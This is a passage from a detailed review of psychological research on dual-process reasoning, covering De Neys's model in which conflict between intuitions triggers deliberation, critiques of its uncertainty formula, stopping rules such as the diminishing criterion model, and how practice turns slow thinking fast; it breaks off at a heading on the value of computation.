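Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, tested whether group sizes influence people who are trying to ignore them. Participants estimated the probability that someone belonged to a group, either from the statistics or from their beliefs about what the group's members are like. The three experiments had 45, 41 and 45 participants, all new to this kind of problem. The groups were extremely unequal in the first experiment (such as 995 and 5), moderately unequal in the second (such as 700 and 300), and similarly unequal but smaller in the third (such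 as 70 and 30).

When people judged by belief, a higher score meant an estimate closer to the stereotype. In the first experiment, the average score was 84 when the group sizes agreed with the stereotype and 65 when they didn't. The scores were 70 and 61 in the second experiment, and 71 and 61 in the third. For both kinds of judgement, people were also slower and less confident when the two sources of information disagreed. So the influence of group size isn't limited to ratios as extreme as 995 to 5. The larger shift in the first experiment also suggests that people respond to how unequal the groups are, as well as to which is bigger, though different people took part in each experiment.

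Zhu and colleagues interpret this as logical intuition because they take judgements of belief to be fast and automatic, but their data give little reason to think these judgements are. People took six to seven seconds to judge by belief, no faster than they judged by statistics. They had no deadline or memory load, so they could deliberate, and they may have found it odd to ignore plainly relevant information. The experiments are better evidence that people find group sizes hard to disregard than that they process them intuitively.

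Exclusivity is a claim about which answers the fast system can produce, so whether those answers come from logic or from surface cues matters less to it than to the stronger claim that the fast system is sensitive to logic or probability as such. Someone who picks "accountant" because 995 is a big number has still found the right answer without deliberating, and that answer can compete with "clown". The cues are a problem for the stronger claim because they help only when they happen to agree with logic or probability. Picking the bigger number works for Person L but fails for the marbles, where it leads to the large tray.

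### Could people have deliberated anyway?

A deadline can't prove that nobody deliberated, but De Neys points out that the early evidence for exclusivity, the idea that only slow thinking produces certain answers, came from the same methods. The early studies usually used either time pressure or a memory load, while newer experiments often combine the two. Making the limits even stricter typically doesn't change the results.

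If quick deliberation produces the early right answers, then people can deliberate in about the time it takes to read the question, while also remembering a pattern of dots. Deliberation would then be neither very slow nor very demanding, which makes it hard to explain why so many people still get the problem wrong when they have all the time they want.

The objection is stronger for the syllogisms than for the group-size problems. Bago and De Neys showed each syllogism's premises before its conclusion, and the three-second limit began only when the conclusion appeared, so people had about four seconds beforehand to start reasoning. In the group-size problems, people saw the numbers only when the clock started, so they couldn't weigh them against the stereotype in advance. These are also the problems where guessing and matching explain the least, so they are the best evidence against exclusivity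 in the 2017 experiments.

### Problems that nobody has practised

If correct intuitions come from practice, people can't have them for problems unlike any they have seen before. The bat-and-ball problem with new prices is an awkward case because a tempting answer still comes to mind at once, but nobody can have memorised the right one.

How widely this objection applies depends on what counts as a new question. Hardly anyone has been asked about Person L before, but people can answer using a rule everyone has already learned, that common things turn up more often than rare ones.

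Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Bago and De Neys always offered two options, and they accept that people probably can't come up with the conclusion of a syllogism by intuition alone. They argue that this doesn't count against logical intuitions, since someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it. That is fair, but their results provide little evidence about problems where people have to work out a number for themselves.

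Ghasemi and colleagues describe a training experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, in which people solved problems like the bat and ball under time pressure and memory load, before and after a brief explanation of how the problems work. Those who received the explanation gave more right answers under pressure afterwards. This suggests that people can soon learn to answer quickly where they once had to deliberate. But it fits less closely with Ghasemi's own results than it might seem to, because Boissin tested the skill she had taught, while Ghasemi looked for a skill's influence on a different judgement.

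Exclusivity is false as a general rule about educated adults and familiar kinds of problem, because people's first answer is often right even when they have had almost no chance to deliberate. It could still be true of problems where an old habit suggests the wrong answer and the right one takes a method the person has never practised, since none of these experiments isolates that case.

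## Uncertainty between competing intuitions as the trigger for deliberation

In De Neys's working model, the fast system switches on deliberation when competing intuitions are about equally strong. He compares this to choosing a dessert. John loves ice cream and dislikes cupcakes, so he takes the ice cream without thinking. Steve likes both equally, so he has to think. He might try to remember what he had last time, or decide that the cupcake is healthier because it has blueberries.

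### How the model works

In the model, an intuition is an answer that comes to mind with a strength between 0 and 1. Its strength grows, peaks and fades, and the height of the peak depends mainly on practice. Adults can have an intuition about the proportions in the marble problem because they learned fractions at school, though some have practiced them far more than others.

The difference between the two strengths determines how uncertain the person is:

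U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, and the bars mean that the size of the difference counts regardless of which intuition is stronger. U is 1 when the strengths are equal and 0 when one intuition has full strength and the other has none. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold, d, and continues until U falls below it again.

De Neys doesn't give d a value and thinks it may vary from task to task. If d were 0.7, for example, people would deliberate whenever the strengths of the two intuitions differed by less than 0.3.

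| Intuitions | Strengths | U | Deliberation if d = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear favourite | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Two close rivals | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Two strong rivals | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Two feeble rivals | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| A single strong intuition | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| A single weak intuition | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| None | 0 | 1 | Yes |

If the intuition for "large tray" has a strength of 0.9 and the one for "small tray" 0.3, uncertainty (U) is 0.4 and the person takes the large tray without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. A missing intuition counts as 0, so someone who is asked for the square root of 19,163 and has no intuitive answer is as uncertain as possible and has to work it out.

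This explains how people can have the right answer in mind and still give the wrong one. It also fits the finding that people who choose the tempting answer are often a little less confident when a problem contains a conflict. With 11 red marbles in the large tray, nothing competes with "large tray" and U is 0.1. With nine red marbles, U might be 0.4, which is enough to cause some doubt but not to trigger deliberation.

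Whether someone deliberates also depends on when they answer. Suppose "large tray" comes to mind first and levels off at a strength of 0.7 while "small tray" is still getting stronger. U passes the threshold when "small tray" reaches 0.4. Anyone who answers before then picks the large tray without deliberating, even if they would have started to doubt that answer a moment later.

The model isn't circular, because U depends only on intuitions the person already has.

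### Problems with the formula

When someone first sees a problem, neither intuition has any strength yet. The formula then gives U = 1, so deliberation should start at once on every problem, which is the waste that a serial model is supposed to avoid. De Neys describes the time course from the point where one intuition is already ahead, so this doesn't come up. He could add a short delay, but he would then have to say how long people wait before they treat a problem as one that brings no intuition to mind.

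He does discuss the strong and feeble rivals in the table, and calls the formula "most likely an oversimplification". It gives U = 0.9 for both pairs, but a clash between two faint hunches hardly seems worth the effort of deliberating. He suggests multiplying by the strengths:

U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

The strong pair of intuitions now scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65 and the weak pair 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The threshold would have to be lowered from 0.7 for the strong pair to reach it, but that is easy to change. A worse problem is that U is 0 whenever either strength is 0, so someone with only one weak intuition, or none, would never deliberate. Almost every theorist expects people to deliberate in these cases, so the new formula would need a separate rule for them.

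De Neys also suggests that people deliberate sooner when the strengths of their intuitions fluctuate a lot. He would multiply the original U by the variability of each intuition. But if two equally strong intuitions both held steady, their variability would be close to 0, and so would U. Steve, who has always liked ice cream and cupcakes equally, would then choose without deliberating. De Neys presents both formulas as speculation for others to test, and no simple product of these quantities may work.

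The original formula also leaves confident mistakes unchecked. If "10 cents" comes to mind with a strength of 0.9 and nothing else does, U is 0.1 and the person writes it down. This fits the many people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. The others would stop and think only if a competing intuition had a strength above 0.6. Even if "not 10 cents" counts as a competitor, as Kołeczek and Sekerdej suggest, 0.6 is high for an intuition that most people never act on. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A threshold low enough for "10 cents" to trigger deliberation on its own, say 0.05, would also make people deliberate about every other answer with a strength below 0.95.

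### Three or more intuitions

When there are more than two intuitions, the formula needs a rule for combining their strengths. One option is to use the standard deviation, but De Neys points out that it is the same for strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 as for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, even though the two strongest intuitions are close only in the second set. Comparing just the two strongest intuitions works better, giving U = 0.2 for the first set and U = 1 for the second.

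That still isn't enough if several intuitions support the same answer. Grüning and Krueger (2023), in *More than two intuitions*, argue that this is the normal situation and not the rare one De Neys takes it to be. In their example, John is choosing between a cupcake and an apple. The cupcake's taste counts for 0.8. The apple has a good taste (0.6), is healthy (0.5) and has three minor attractions worth 0.1 each. They compare three ways of combining these numbers, and putting the results into the formula shows how much depends on the choice:

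| Rule | Cupcake | Apple | U | What John does if d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest intuition for each | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Deliberates |
| Average the intuitions for each | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.48 | Takes the cupcake |
| Add up the intuitions for each | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.40 | Takes the apple |

So the same preferences can lead John to deliberate, take the cupcake at once or take the apple at once. Adding can also produce totals above 1, and U would be negative if the totals differed by more than 1. De Neys calls this an excellent point and agrees that only experiments can show which rule people follow.

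Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, raise a related worry about development. Adults know more mental shortcuts than children, so by De Neys's account they should run into more conflicts and think for longer, even though shortcuts are usually supposed to save time. De Neys could reply that practice also makes some intuitions much stronger than others, which would reduce uncertainty (U).

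### The feeling of rightness

Ackerman and Morsanyi mainly object that psychologists already had an account of the switch to deliberation, and Newman and Thompson raise the same objection. In Valerie Thompson's theory, a weak feeling of rightness about one's first answer triggers deliberation.

Researchers measure this feeling in two-response experiments by asking people how right their first answer feels. They also record rethinking time, which is how long people then spend on the final answer, and whether that answer differs from the first. When the first answer feels less right, people tend to rethink longer and are more likely to change it.

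The feeling depends on more than whether there is a rival answer. An answer that comes to mind quickly and easily feels more right, and Ackerman and Morsanyi say that a conclusion that is easy to believe does too. People's opinions of themselves also matter, so someone who thinks they can't do probability may distrust any answer they give to the marble problem. These cues are often misleading, which is why "10 cents" can feel so right.

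Newman and Thompson regard uncertainty as more or less the opposite of the feeling of rightness, and conflict between intuitions as one of several things that affect it. De Neys agrees that the feeling has essentially the same role as U and suggests combining the two accounts. But the accounts sometimes make different predictions. If hard-to-read print weakened both intuitions in the marble problem, from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1, the difference would still be 0.6, so U wouldn't change and the person shouldn't deliberate any more than before. In Thompson's account, the answer should feel less right because it came less easily, and the person should be more likely to rethink it.

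The feeling of rightness has a practical advantage because people can report it. Nobody can observe the strength of an intuition directly, and it would be circular to infer that two intuitions were close in strength because someone deliberated. De Neys says that people consciously feel uncertain, even if they don't know why, so he can also use confidence ratings, but a low rating then supports both accounts equally.

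It is also hard to show that the feeling *causes* the rethinking. A difficult problem might make people less confident and also take longer to solve, even if their confidence didn't affect how long they spent. De Neys's objection to low fluency also applies to Thompson's account, which still has to explain why an answer feels less right on a conflict problem. If the reason is a competing intuition, U could help produce the feeling, and the two accounts would describe different stages of one process.

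Newman and Thompson's other example of being sure that something is wrong is a firefighter who suddenly senses the need to leave the building at once. De Neys can explain this case more easily than the one about the capital of Botswana, because "get out" can be a strong intuition with no rival, which makes U low and leads to immediate action. De Neys sees no need to add separate feelings of rightness, wrongness and error to the model, but says he would change his mind if different feelings predicted different amounts of rethinking.

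### Putting intuitions in conflict

Testing the model directly requires changing the relative strength of people's intuitions and measuring whether they deliberate more. *Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (2017) describes an early attempt with problems like the one about Person L. The researchers varied whether the group sizes or the description came first, expecting this to make one intuition stronger. Unexpectedly, the order had opposite effects on people's first and final answers. The researchers explained this by suggesting that intuitions grow, peak and decay, so whichever is stronger at first may be weaker later. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a model with adjustable rates of growth and decay can fit many patterns.

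A more recent experiment, *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation*, put the conflict within the description, which alone could suggest two answers, as it might if L were both funny and meticulous with figures. Each of the 263 participants completed six conditions, in varying order. The conditions differed in whether the description suggested one group or two, and in which of these the group sizes supported.

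More conflict between intuitions made people take more account of the group sizes when estimating probabilities, lowered their confidence, and slowed their answers. De Neys's model predicts all three effects. Because the same people took part in every condition, the results can't be due to differences between groups of participants.

The longer times are the main evidence for deliberation, but they don't show what people did with the extra time. They may have been comparing the group sizes with the description, looking for a reason to support their first impression, or just hesitating. Braem, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, argue that conflict could slow decisions without a separate slow system. On their view, people gather evidence for each option until they have enough to choose. Conflict can make them more cautious, so they wait for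 more evidence, but they are still doing the same kind of thinking.

The better use of group sizes isn't conclusive either, because a mixed description is less informative. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 are engineers and the rest are lawyers, and that a description fits engineers nine times as well as lawyers. The chance that it describes an engineer is then 79%. If an added detail fits lawyers six times as well as engineers, the whole description favours engineers by only 1.5 to 1, and the chance drops to 39%, much closer to the 30% based on group sizes alone. A person's estimate could also move closer to 30% simply because the description favours engineers less strongly.

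*Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* reports that people use base rates (the share of a population that belongs to each group) more when something makes them deliberate about them. So deliberation could have caused the improvement in the conflict experiment. Repeating the experiment while people remember a pattern of dots could test this. The improvement should shrink if it came from deliberation and stay about the same if it came from the weaker description.

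The experiment is also a limited test of exclusivity. Both competing answers can come from stereotypes, and nobody doubts that stereotypes work quickly. Someone who still believed in exclusivity could accept that two such intuitions can trigger deliberation but deny that this ever happens with an intuition like "5 cents". The experiment supports the idea that conflict between intuitions makes people think for longer, but it is weaker evidence that this is how people correct their mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem.

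### Uncertain but not deliberating

The case for several triggers starts with the observation that uncertain people don't always deliberate. Pennycook (2023), in *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, gives the example of a problem so complicated that people don't try to solve it. Asked for the square root of 19,163, many people would have no answer in mind, so U would be 1, but they wouldn't try to work it out.

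Pennycook's objection is somewhat more credible because he had earlier helped develop a model in which conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation. He now suspects that uncertainty often accompanies the causes of deliberation without being one itself. De Neys had already suggested including the cost of deliberating in U, so that people would count as less uncertain as they lost interest in a problem. But someone who gives up on calculating a square root is no more certain of the answer than before. It would be clearer to keep U as a measure of uncertainty and treat the cost as a separate influence on whether people deliberate.

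Pennycook also says that people sometimes deliberate when they are not very uncertain, though he doesn't give a clear example. One example would be an accountant who is sure of a total but adds up the column again because a mistake would be expensive or because checking is part of the job, neither of which involves a rival answer.

Some people enjoy mental effort, and some habitually question their first impressions. Questionnaires can measure both tendencies, and De Neys suggests that people with these tendencies may have a lower threshold. If two intuitions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, U is 0.4, so someone with a threshold of 0.3 would deliberate and someone with a threshold of 0.7 wouldn't. Uncertainty remains the only trigger, but much of the explanation then depends on the threshold, and the model doesn't explain what sets it. Ackerman and Morsanyi call the threshold mysterious, and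 list other influences on how long people reason, including instructions, time pressure, knowledge and anxiety.

### Signals from outside the problem

Some triggers have nothing to do with the answers people are considering. Kołeczek and Sekerdej mention experiments in which people deliberated more when they had to frown, when the text was hard to read or when the experimenter told them to think carefully. In *Switching*, Oyserman (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated wedding photographs before taking Frederick's three-question test. Half of them saw a conventional wedding, with a white dress and a tiered white cake. The others saw a couple in purple and green and a cake decorated with cogs, and they did better on the test. Oyserman argues that the odd photographs gave people a sense that something was wrong, which made them think more carefully about whatever came next.

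Direct instructions aside, these manipulations are subtle and have replicated poorly, so it would be unwise to base a theory on any one of them. Still, it would be surprising if nothing in people's surroundings ever made them more careful. De Neys agrees, and says he omitted external triggers from the model because they were never what he was trying to explain. He suggests that external signals might lower the threshold for deliberation or change the strength of an intuition.

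These possibilities lead to different predictions. A lower threshold should make people deliberate more about all sorts of problems, including easy ones. A change in the strength of one intuition should affect only the problems that involve that intuition. Unless researchers test these differences, they can explain almost any result by adjusting the strengths or the threshold after the fact. The claim that uncertainty is the only trigger would then be unfalsifiable and not very informative.

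### Control set in advance

Slow thinking can also influence people before they have any intuitions about a problem. In *Deliberative control is more than just reactive*, Cho, Teoh and colleagues (2023) distinguish reactive control, which responds to a difficulty once it arises, from proactive control, which people set up beforehand. De Neys's model covers only reactive control.

In experiments on food choices, people told to focus on health thought of health sooner and gave it more weight compared with taste. In experiments on sharing money under time pressure, selfish people looked first at what they stood to gain, and this bias appeared within a few hundred milliseconds. So people's goals can affect which intuitions they have, how strong these are and which comes first.

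Suppose a teacher tells a class to watch out for proportions, and the students then see the marble problem. "Small tray" might now have a strength of 0.8 and "large tray" only 0.3. U is 0.5, so the students choose the small tray without deliberating. Slow thinking helped them get the right answer, but it did so before U had any role. A low U can therefore result from earlier deliberation, so a fast right answer doesn't always come from the fast system alone.

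De Neys accepts that the model should include proactive control, and he doesn't deny that the slow system can start reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that there must always be an opening stage without deliberation. A dieter who walks into a cafeteria thinking hard about health is already deliberating before seeing the food. De Neys could say that the dieter is deliberating about a goal, not yet about a particular dish, but he would then need a way to tell where one problem ends and the next begins.

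### Emotion as the signal

Uncertainty may also affect people through emotion. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual-Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue that theorists have neglected the emotional side of feelings such as rightness, error and uncertainty, and that emotion plays an important part in triggering deliberation. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no new experiment.

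The philosopher Charlie Kurth makes a similar case in *Why is system 1/system 2 switching affectively loaded?* (2023). He observes that people feel uneasy when a routine task suddenly becomes difficult, but usually not when it gets harder gradually. He thinks the unease is an alarm that draws attention to the problem and prompts people to think. He cites research in which anxiety led people to reflect and look for information about difficult political issues, such as immigration and climate change. He also notes that when a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, a feeling of familiarity keeps them searching their memory. Because these feelings have different causes and effects, Kurth suspects that there are several alarms.

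De Neys replies that uncertainty can upset people but doesn't have to. Someone can notice calmly that two answers seem equally good and decide to work it out. Kurth himself observes that when a task gets harder gradually, people put in more effort without feeling uneasy, which supports De Neys's point.

Emotion would be a separate trigger for deliberation only if it had an effect beyond that of uncertainty. If unease is just what uncertainty feels like, De Neys can accept everything Cortial and colleagues say about its emotional nature without changing his formula. To separate the two, researchers could compare people who are equally confident in their first answers but differ in how uneasy they feel. If the more uneasy people spent longer rethinking, a measure of uncertainty alone would not be enough to predict when people deliberate.

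## What deliberation changes and what makes it stop

Once deliberation starts in De Neys's model, the slow system works on the fast system's intuitions. It strengthens or weakens them, or adds a new one, and the person gives whichever answer ends up clearly strongest. The fast system therefore has to keep running throughout.

### What the slow system does

De Neys gives deliberation four functions in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them and regulation.

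Controlling a response means holding it back. Someone who distrusts the answer "10 cents" doesn't write it down, and the answer loses strength, though how this happens is an open question. The person might suppress it directly or strengthen a competing answer. De Neys also cites a proposal by Martiny-Huenger and colleagues that an intuition fades by itself if the person doesn't act on it, so the only effort is in waiting. If they are right, a forced pause should improve people's answers even when a memory task keeps them from thinking.

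The slow system can also generate an answer. Few people have one ready for 220 × 30, so they multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, then append two zeros to get 6,600, holding each result in mind during the next step. The fast system then has a new intuition, "6,600". De Neys says that peak strength depends on practice, which suggests this intuition should be weak, since hardly anyone has practised 220 × 30. Yet someone who has just worked it out is usually sure of the result. "Strength" seems to cover both how readily an answer comes to mind and how much the person trusts it. In the model, a calculation can end deliberation only if strength includes trust.

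Justification means finding an argument for an intuition. A person drawn to the large tray might reason that nine chances to win are better than one, which strengthens the intuition without making the tray a better choice. People also find good reasons for correct answers. In a later two-response experiment by Bago and De Neys, participants could usually explain why their correct final answers were right, but often struggled to explain correct initial answers.

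Regulation means managing the thinking itself. *Metareasoning* describes this kind of control, which includes directing attention, starting a new strategy and dropping one that is failing. For example, someone might stop guessing prices for the bat and ball and write an equation. Regulation is the hardest function to fit into the model, because changing strategy needn't alter the strength of any answer. It could still affect the fast system indirectly, by drawing attention to a different part of the problem and so bringing different intuitions to mind.

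### The feedback loop

Deliberation changes the strengths of the intuitions and therefore the uncertainty (U). In De Neys's model, deliberation ends when this feedback brings U back below the threshold. The table shows how this could happen in the marble problem with a threshold of 0.7.

| What happens | "Large tray" | "Small tray" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers come to mind | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Deliberation starts |
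| The person suppresses "large tray" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Stops, takes the small tray |
| Or finds an argument for "large tray" | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Stops, takes the large tray |
| Or looks for an argument and finds none | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Keeps deliberating |

In De Neys's account, the strengths update automatically, so no inner supervisor has to decide when the person has thought enough. The account therefore avoids both the regress and the homunculus.

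But the arithmetic suggests that the loop favours whichever answer is already ahead, whether or not it is right. To end deliberation by suppressing "large tray", the person has to push it from 0.7 to below 0.3. On the way down it passes 0.6, where the two answers are equally strong and U reaches 1, so people who change their minds have to become more uncertain first. To end deliberation by defending "large tray", they only have to raise it from 0.7 to just above 0.9. If both kinds of change take similar effort, rationalising is easier than changing one's mind.

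Thinking can also make people more uncertain when it turns up a new answer. Suppose a problem brings only one weak intuition to mind, with a strength of 0.2, so that U is 0.8. The person then calculates a different answer and trusts it only slightly more, at 0.3. U rises to 0.9, so they have more reason to deliberate than when they started.

### When the doubt doesn't go away

One objection to De Neys's model is that someone who stays unsure would never stop deliberating. Sirota (2023), in *When a thinker does not want to think*, gives the example of a complex mathematical problem that brings no answer to mind. Uncertainty (U) starts at 1 and stays there if the person makes no progress. Ackerman and Morsanyi say that on De Neys's account, people facing substantial uncertainty are "doomed to think forever".

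De Neys saw this difficulty and suggested that people lose interest in a problem they can't solve, which might weaken all their intuitions about it and so reduce U. But in his main formula, weakening the intuitions this way raises U. Halving strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, gives 0.35 and 0.3, which are closer together, so U rises from 0.9 to 0.95. His suggestion works only with his alternative formula, which multiplies by the strengths.

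Sirota would instead vary the threshold according to how much a correct answer is worth. That can work, though he has the direction reversed. He says a high threshold would keep someone thinking during an important exam, but people in De Neys's model deliberate while U is above the threshold. The exam would therefore have to lower the threshold, and boredom would have to raise it.

In research on how people monitor their own thinking, an older theory called the discrepancy reduction model holds that people set a target for confidence and work until they reach it. Someone with a target of 80% should therefore finish every problem about 80% confident, whether it took ten seconds or two minutes. In practice, people are usually much less confident in the answers that took them longest.

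*A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) explains this with the diminishing criterion model, in which the target level of confidence falls as time passes. A person might require 90% confidence to stop after 10 seconds, 60% after 40 seconds and 40% after a minute. They also have a time limit, at which they stop however confident they are.

To test the model, Ackerman gave 44 students word puzzles such as "pine, crab, sauce", in which they had to find a word that goes with all three (apple). The students rated their confidence three seconds after each puzzle appeared and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Half the students could also choose "don't know". Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups, from the quickest answers to the slowest.

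Students' confidence tended to rise as they worked on a puzzle, but their final confidence was lower on puzzles that took them longer to answer. A level of confidence that wasn't enough for them to stop early on was enough later. In one of the two conditions, the first ratings in the second-quickest group averaged 33 out of 100, and the students kept thinking. In the slowest group, students gave their answers when their *final* ratings also averaged 33.

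The same pattern appeared with 40 other students and 12 misleading problems, including the bat and ball.

Two findings count against a simpler explanation of the falling confidence, which is that people take slowness itself as a sign that an answer is wrong. Ackerman points out that the correlation between time and confidence is usually only moderate (−0.42 in one study by Koriat and colleagues), when it should be very strong if people judged by time alone. Confidence also rises within each puzzle.

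A fixed target combined with a time limit is harder to rule out. People would reach the target quickly on easy puzzles and run out of time at low confidence on hard ones, which on average could look like a gradual decline. The "don't know" button was supposed to settle this, since people with a fixed target could use it whenever they fell short. Students who had the button still gave low-confidence answers after long thought. But unless a wrong answer is worse than admitting ignorance, an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right is worth giving, even for someone whose target was higher.

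Other evidence makes a falling target more plausible. In an experiment by Rosenbaum et al. (2022), people watched a sequence of evidence and chose when to respond, and the amount of evidence they required shrank over time. That task was much simpler than a word puzzle. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov derive a more specific prediction from the model, that the relationship between confidence and time should be curved rather than straight. They apply it to web searches as well as problem solving.

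### Giving up

*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) adds a rule for giving up. In three experiments with 596 people, how often participants opted out depended on the task, the incentives and the person. But the confidence at which they opted out hardly changed, and it didn't depend on how long they had been thinking or whether the button offered "don't know", "skip" or "help". So people seem to require less confidence to give an answer as time passes, give up at a roughly constant level of confidence, and limit how long they think.

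These rules fit into De Neys's model fairly easily, and he agrees that the diminishing criterion model might be a good way to formalise his suggestion. A falling target for confidence corresponds to a rising deliberation threshold. Someone stuck at U = 0.9 stops once the threshold passes 0.9, and takes whichever tray is slightly ahead. Someone with no answer is stuck at U = 1, and can stop only by reaching the time limit or giving up. Keeping rough track of time doesn't require deliberation, so the circularity doesn't return.

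None of these rules protects people from confident mistakes, because someone who is sure of "10 cents" has already met any reasonable target for confidence. In an earlier study by Ackerman, people opted out of about 25% of the word puzzles, and 55% of the answers they gave were right. They opted out of only 7% of problems like the bat and ball, although only about 35% of their answers were right.

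### A chain of fast steps

Several writers think the slow system, described so far as something the fast system calls on, is mostly the fast system used repeatedly.

Kaj Sotala argues in a 2019 essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, that slow thinking is made up of fast steps linked by working memory. Kahneman used 17 × 24 as an example of slow thinking. A person working it out may begin with 10 × 24 = 240, which comes to mind almost as automatically as 2 + 2. They can then get 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28, and add the three numbers to make 408. Each step is fast, but the whole calculation is slow because working memory has to store the results and keep track of what remains to be done.

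Sotala breaks down ten of Kahneman's other examples in the same way. For instance, a person counting the letter "a" on a page recognises each one instantly and keeps the running total in working memory. These are reinterpretations of familiar cases, not experiments, and some are more convincing than others. Sotala is unsure what happens when someone searches their memory to identify a surprising sound.

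In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) reach a similar view from computer models of the mind. The Common Model combines what many such models share. It has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a memory for facts and a memory for procedures. The procedures are if-then rules. A rule fires when its condition matches what is in working memory, and each cycle of matching and firing takes about 50 milliseconds. If a rule for the task exists, the person acts on it. Otherwise, other rules fetch facts from memory and work with those, which takes more cycles.

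In this model, effort could be the number of cycles, so it would vary by degree. Conway-Smith and West also consider that effort might come from repeatedly changing the contents of working memory. Either way, fast thinking uses working memory too. That conflicts with Evans and Stanovich, who define fast processing as the kind that doesn't need it. They could reply that holding a single cue for a moment is very different from keeping track of 240, 140 and 28, but that would also make the difference one of degree.

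Frankish goes furthest, arguing that the fast system generates slow thinking as well as starting it. De Neys takes this to mean that deliberation only recombines what the fast system already contains and never produces a truly new answer, though he doesn't yet see how to test this idea. Whether the answer is new seems to depend mostly on what "new" means, since someone who works out 17 × 24 may find every step familiar but still not have known that the answer was 408.

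### Does this remove the handoff?

If slow thinking is a chain of fast steps, there is no separate system to switch on. A person can start calculating 17 × 24 without already having the answer, 408, as long as no rule supplies an answer and another rule responds to that gap by splitting up the multiplication. Even strict exclusivity is not a problem here, because no single fast step has to produce 408.

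At every step, however, a person can either answer or think further. Someone working out 17 × 24 who has reached 240 could go on to 7 × 24, or guess "about 400" and stop. In the bat-and-ball problem, suppose "10 cents" is in working memory and two rules match it. One rule is to write down any answer that comes to mind, and the other is to check whether the answer fits the question. Whether the person deliberates depends on which rule fires.

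This account still avoids an endless regress of choices, because a rule fires without anyone deciding that it should. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Evans similarly says that some rapid, preconscious process must put together the "ad hoc committees" that handle each reasoning task. The account doesn't explain why the checking rule wins in some people and loses in others, though what they have practised is probably a large part of the answer.

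### How practice makes slow thinking fast

An eight-year-old works out 3 × 10 by adding 10 + 10 + 10, while an adult knows that it is 30 but may go back to adding when they have to explain why. *The distinction between long-term knowledge and short-term control processes* (Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan, 2023) traces research on this change to an 1899 study of telegraph operators. Beginners heard single dots and dashes, but with experience they heard letters, then words, then whole phrases.

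Later experiments showed when the change happens. In a study Schneider and Shiffrin published in 1977, people searched displays for targets. Targets that stayed the same throughout training came to attract attention automatically, but when the targets kept changing, people went on searching step by step however long they practised. Logan found that in tasks such as counting dots, people eventually stop counting and remember the answers to displays they have seen before.

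Practice can make a procedure quicker or replace it with a memory, but only if the practice is consistent. This helps explain why tempting answers are so strong. Picking the option with more winning marbles works whenever the trays are the same size, so people have had plenty of consistent practice at it. Practice can also give them an intuition about proportions, though they have probably had much less practice with those. De Neys acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that logical intuitions develop this way, although some training studies are promising.

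People may also learn *when* to think by practising it. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, applies a standard theory of skill to the monitoring and control of one's own thoughts. The skill develops in three stages, which a student learning to check answers might go through like this:

1. In the declarative stage, the student knows the advice "check that your answer fits every condition" and has to remember it deliberately.
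2. In the associative stage, practice links the advice to particular situations, such as word problems about prices, and the student needs less prompting.
3. In the automatic stage, an if-then rule does the work. A price problem with a suspiciously easy answer makes the student check, with no need to recall the advice.

This explains how earlier slow thinking can help start later slow thinking without circularity. The student deliberated about checking last month, and the resulting rule is now part of the fast system. The first deliberation doesn't need such a rule, because a teacher can prompt it or the student can meet a problem that brings no answer to mind.

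According to Sotala, a rule like this requires the person to recognise the kind of problem quickly, know a better procedure and have already linked the two. If any of these is missing, the answer "10 cents" goes unchecked. People can also learn a bad rule, and a student who automatically checked everything would lose the time that fast thinking is supposed to save. Conway-Smith therefore distinguishes skill, which adapts to circumstances, from rigid habit.

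He also proposes that training lowers what he calls the metacognitive threshold, which is how strong a mental state must be for a person to notice it. This is separate from the deliberation threshold. With training, people who choose the large tray but feel slightly less confident than they would without a conflict might notice that faint doubt and act on it. Conway-Smith supports the theory with working computer models and existing research on attention and mindfulness training, so its application to reasoning problems is still a prediction. A lack of feedback may be an obstacle, since people who answer "10 cents" often never find out that they were wrong, so they have no reason to start practising.

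## Handing off when the value of thinking exceeds its cost

Whether people keep thinking depends not only on how uncertain they are, but also on whether a better answer is worth the time and effort of finding it. This is why they may give up on a difficult square root or recheck a total they are already sure of. Computer scientists built a theory around this trade-off, and neuroscientists have since used it to model when animals and people switch from habit to planning.

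### The value of a computation

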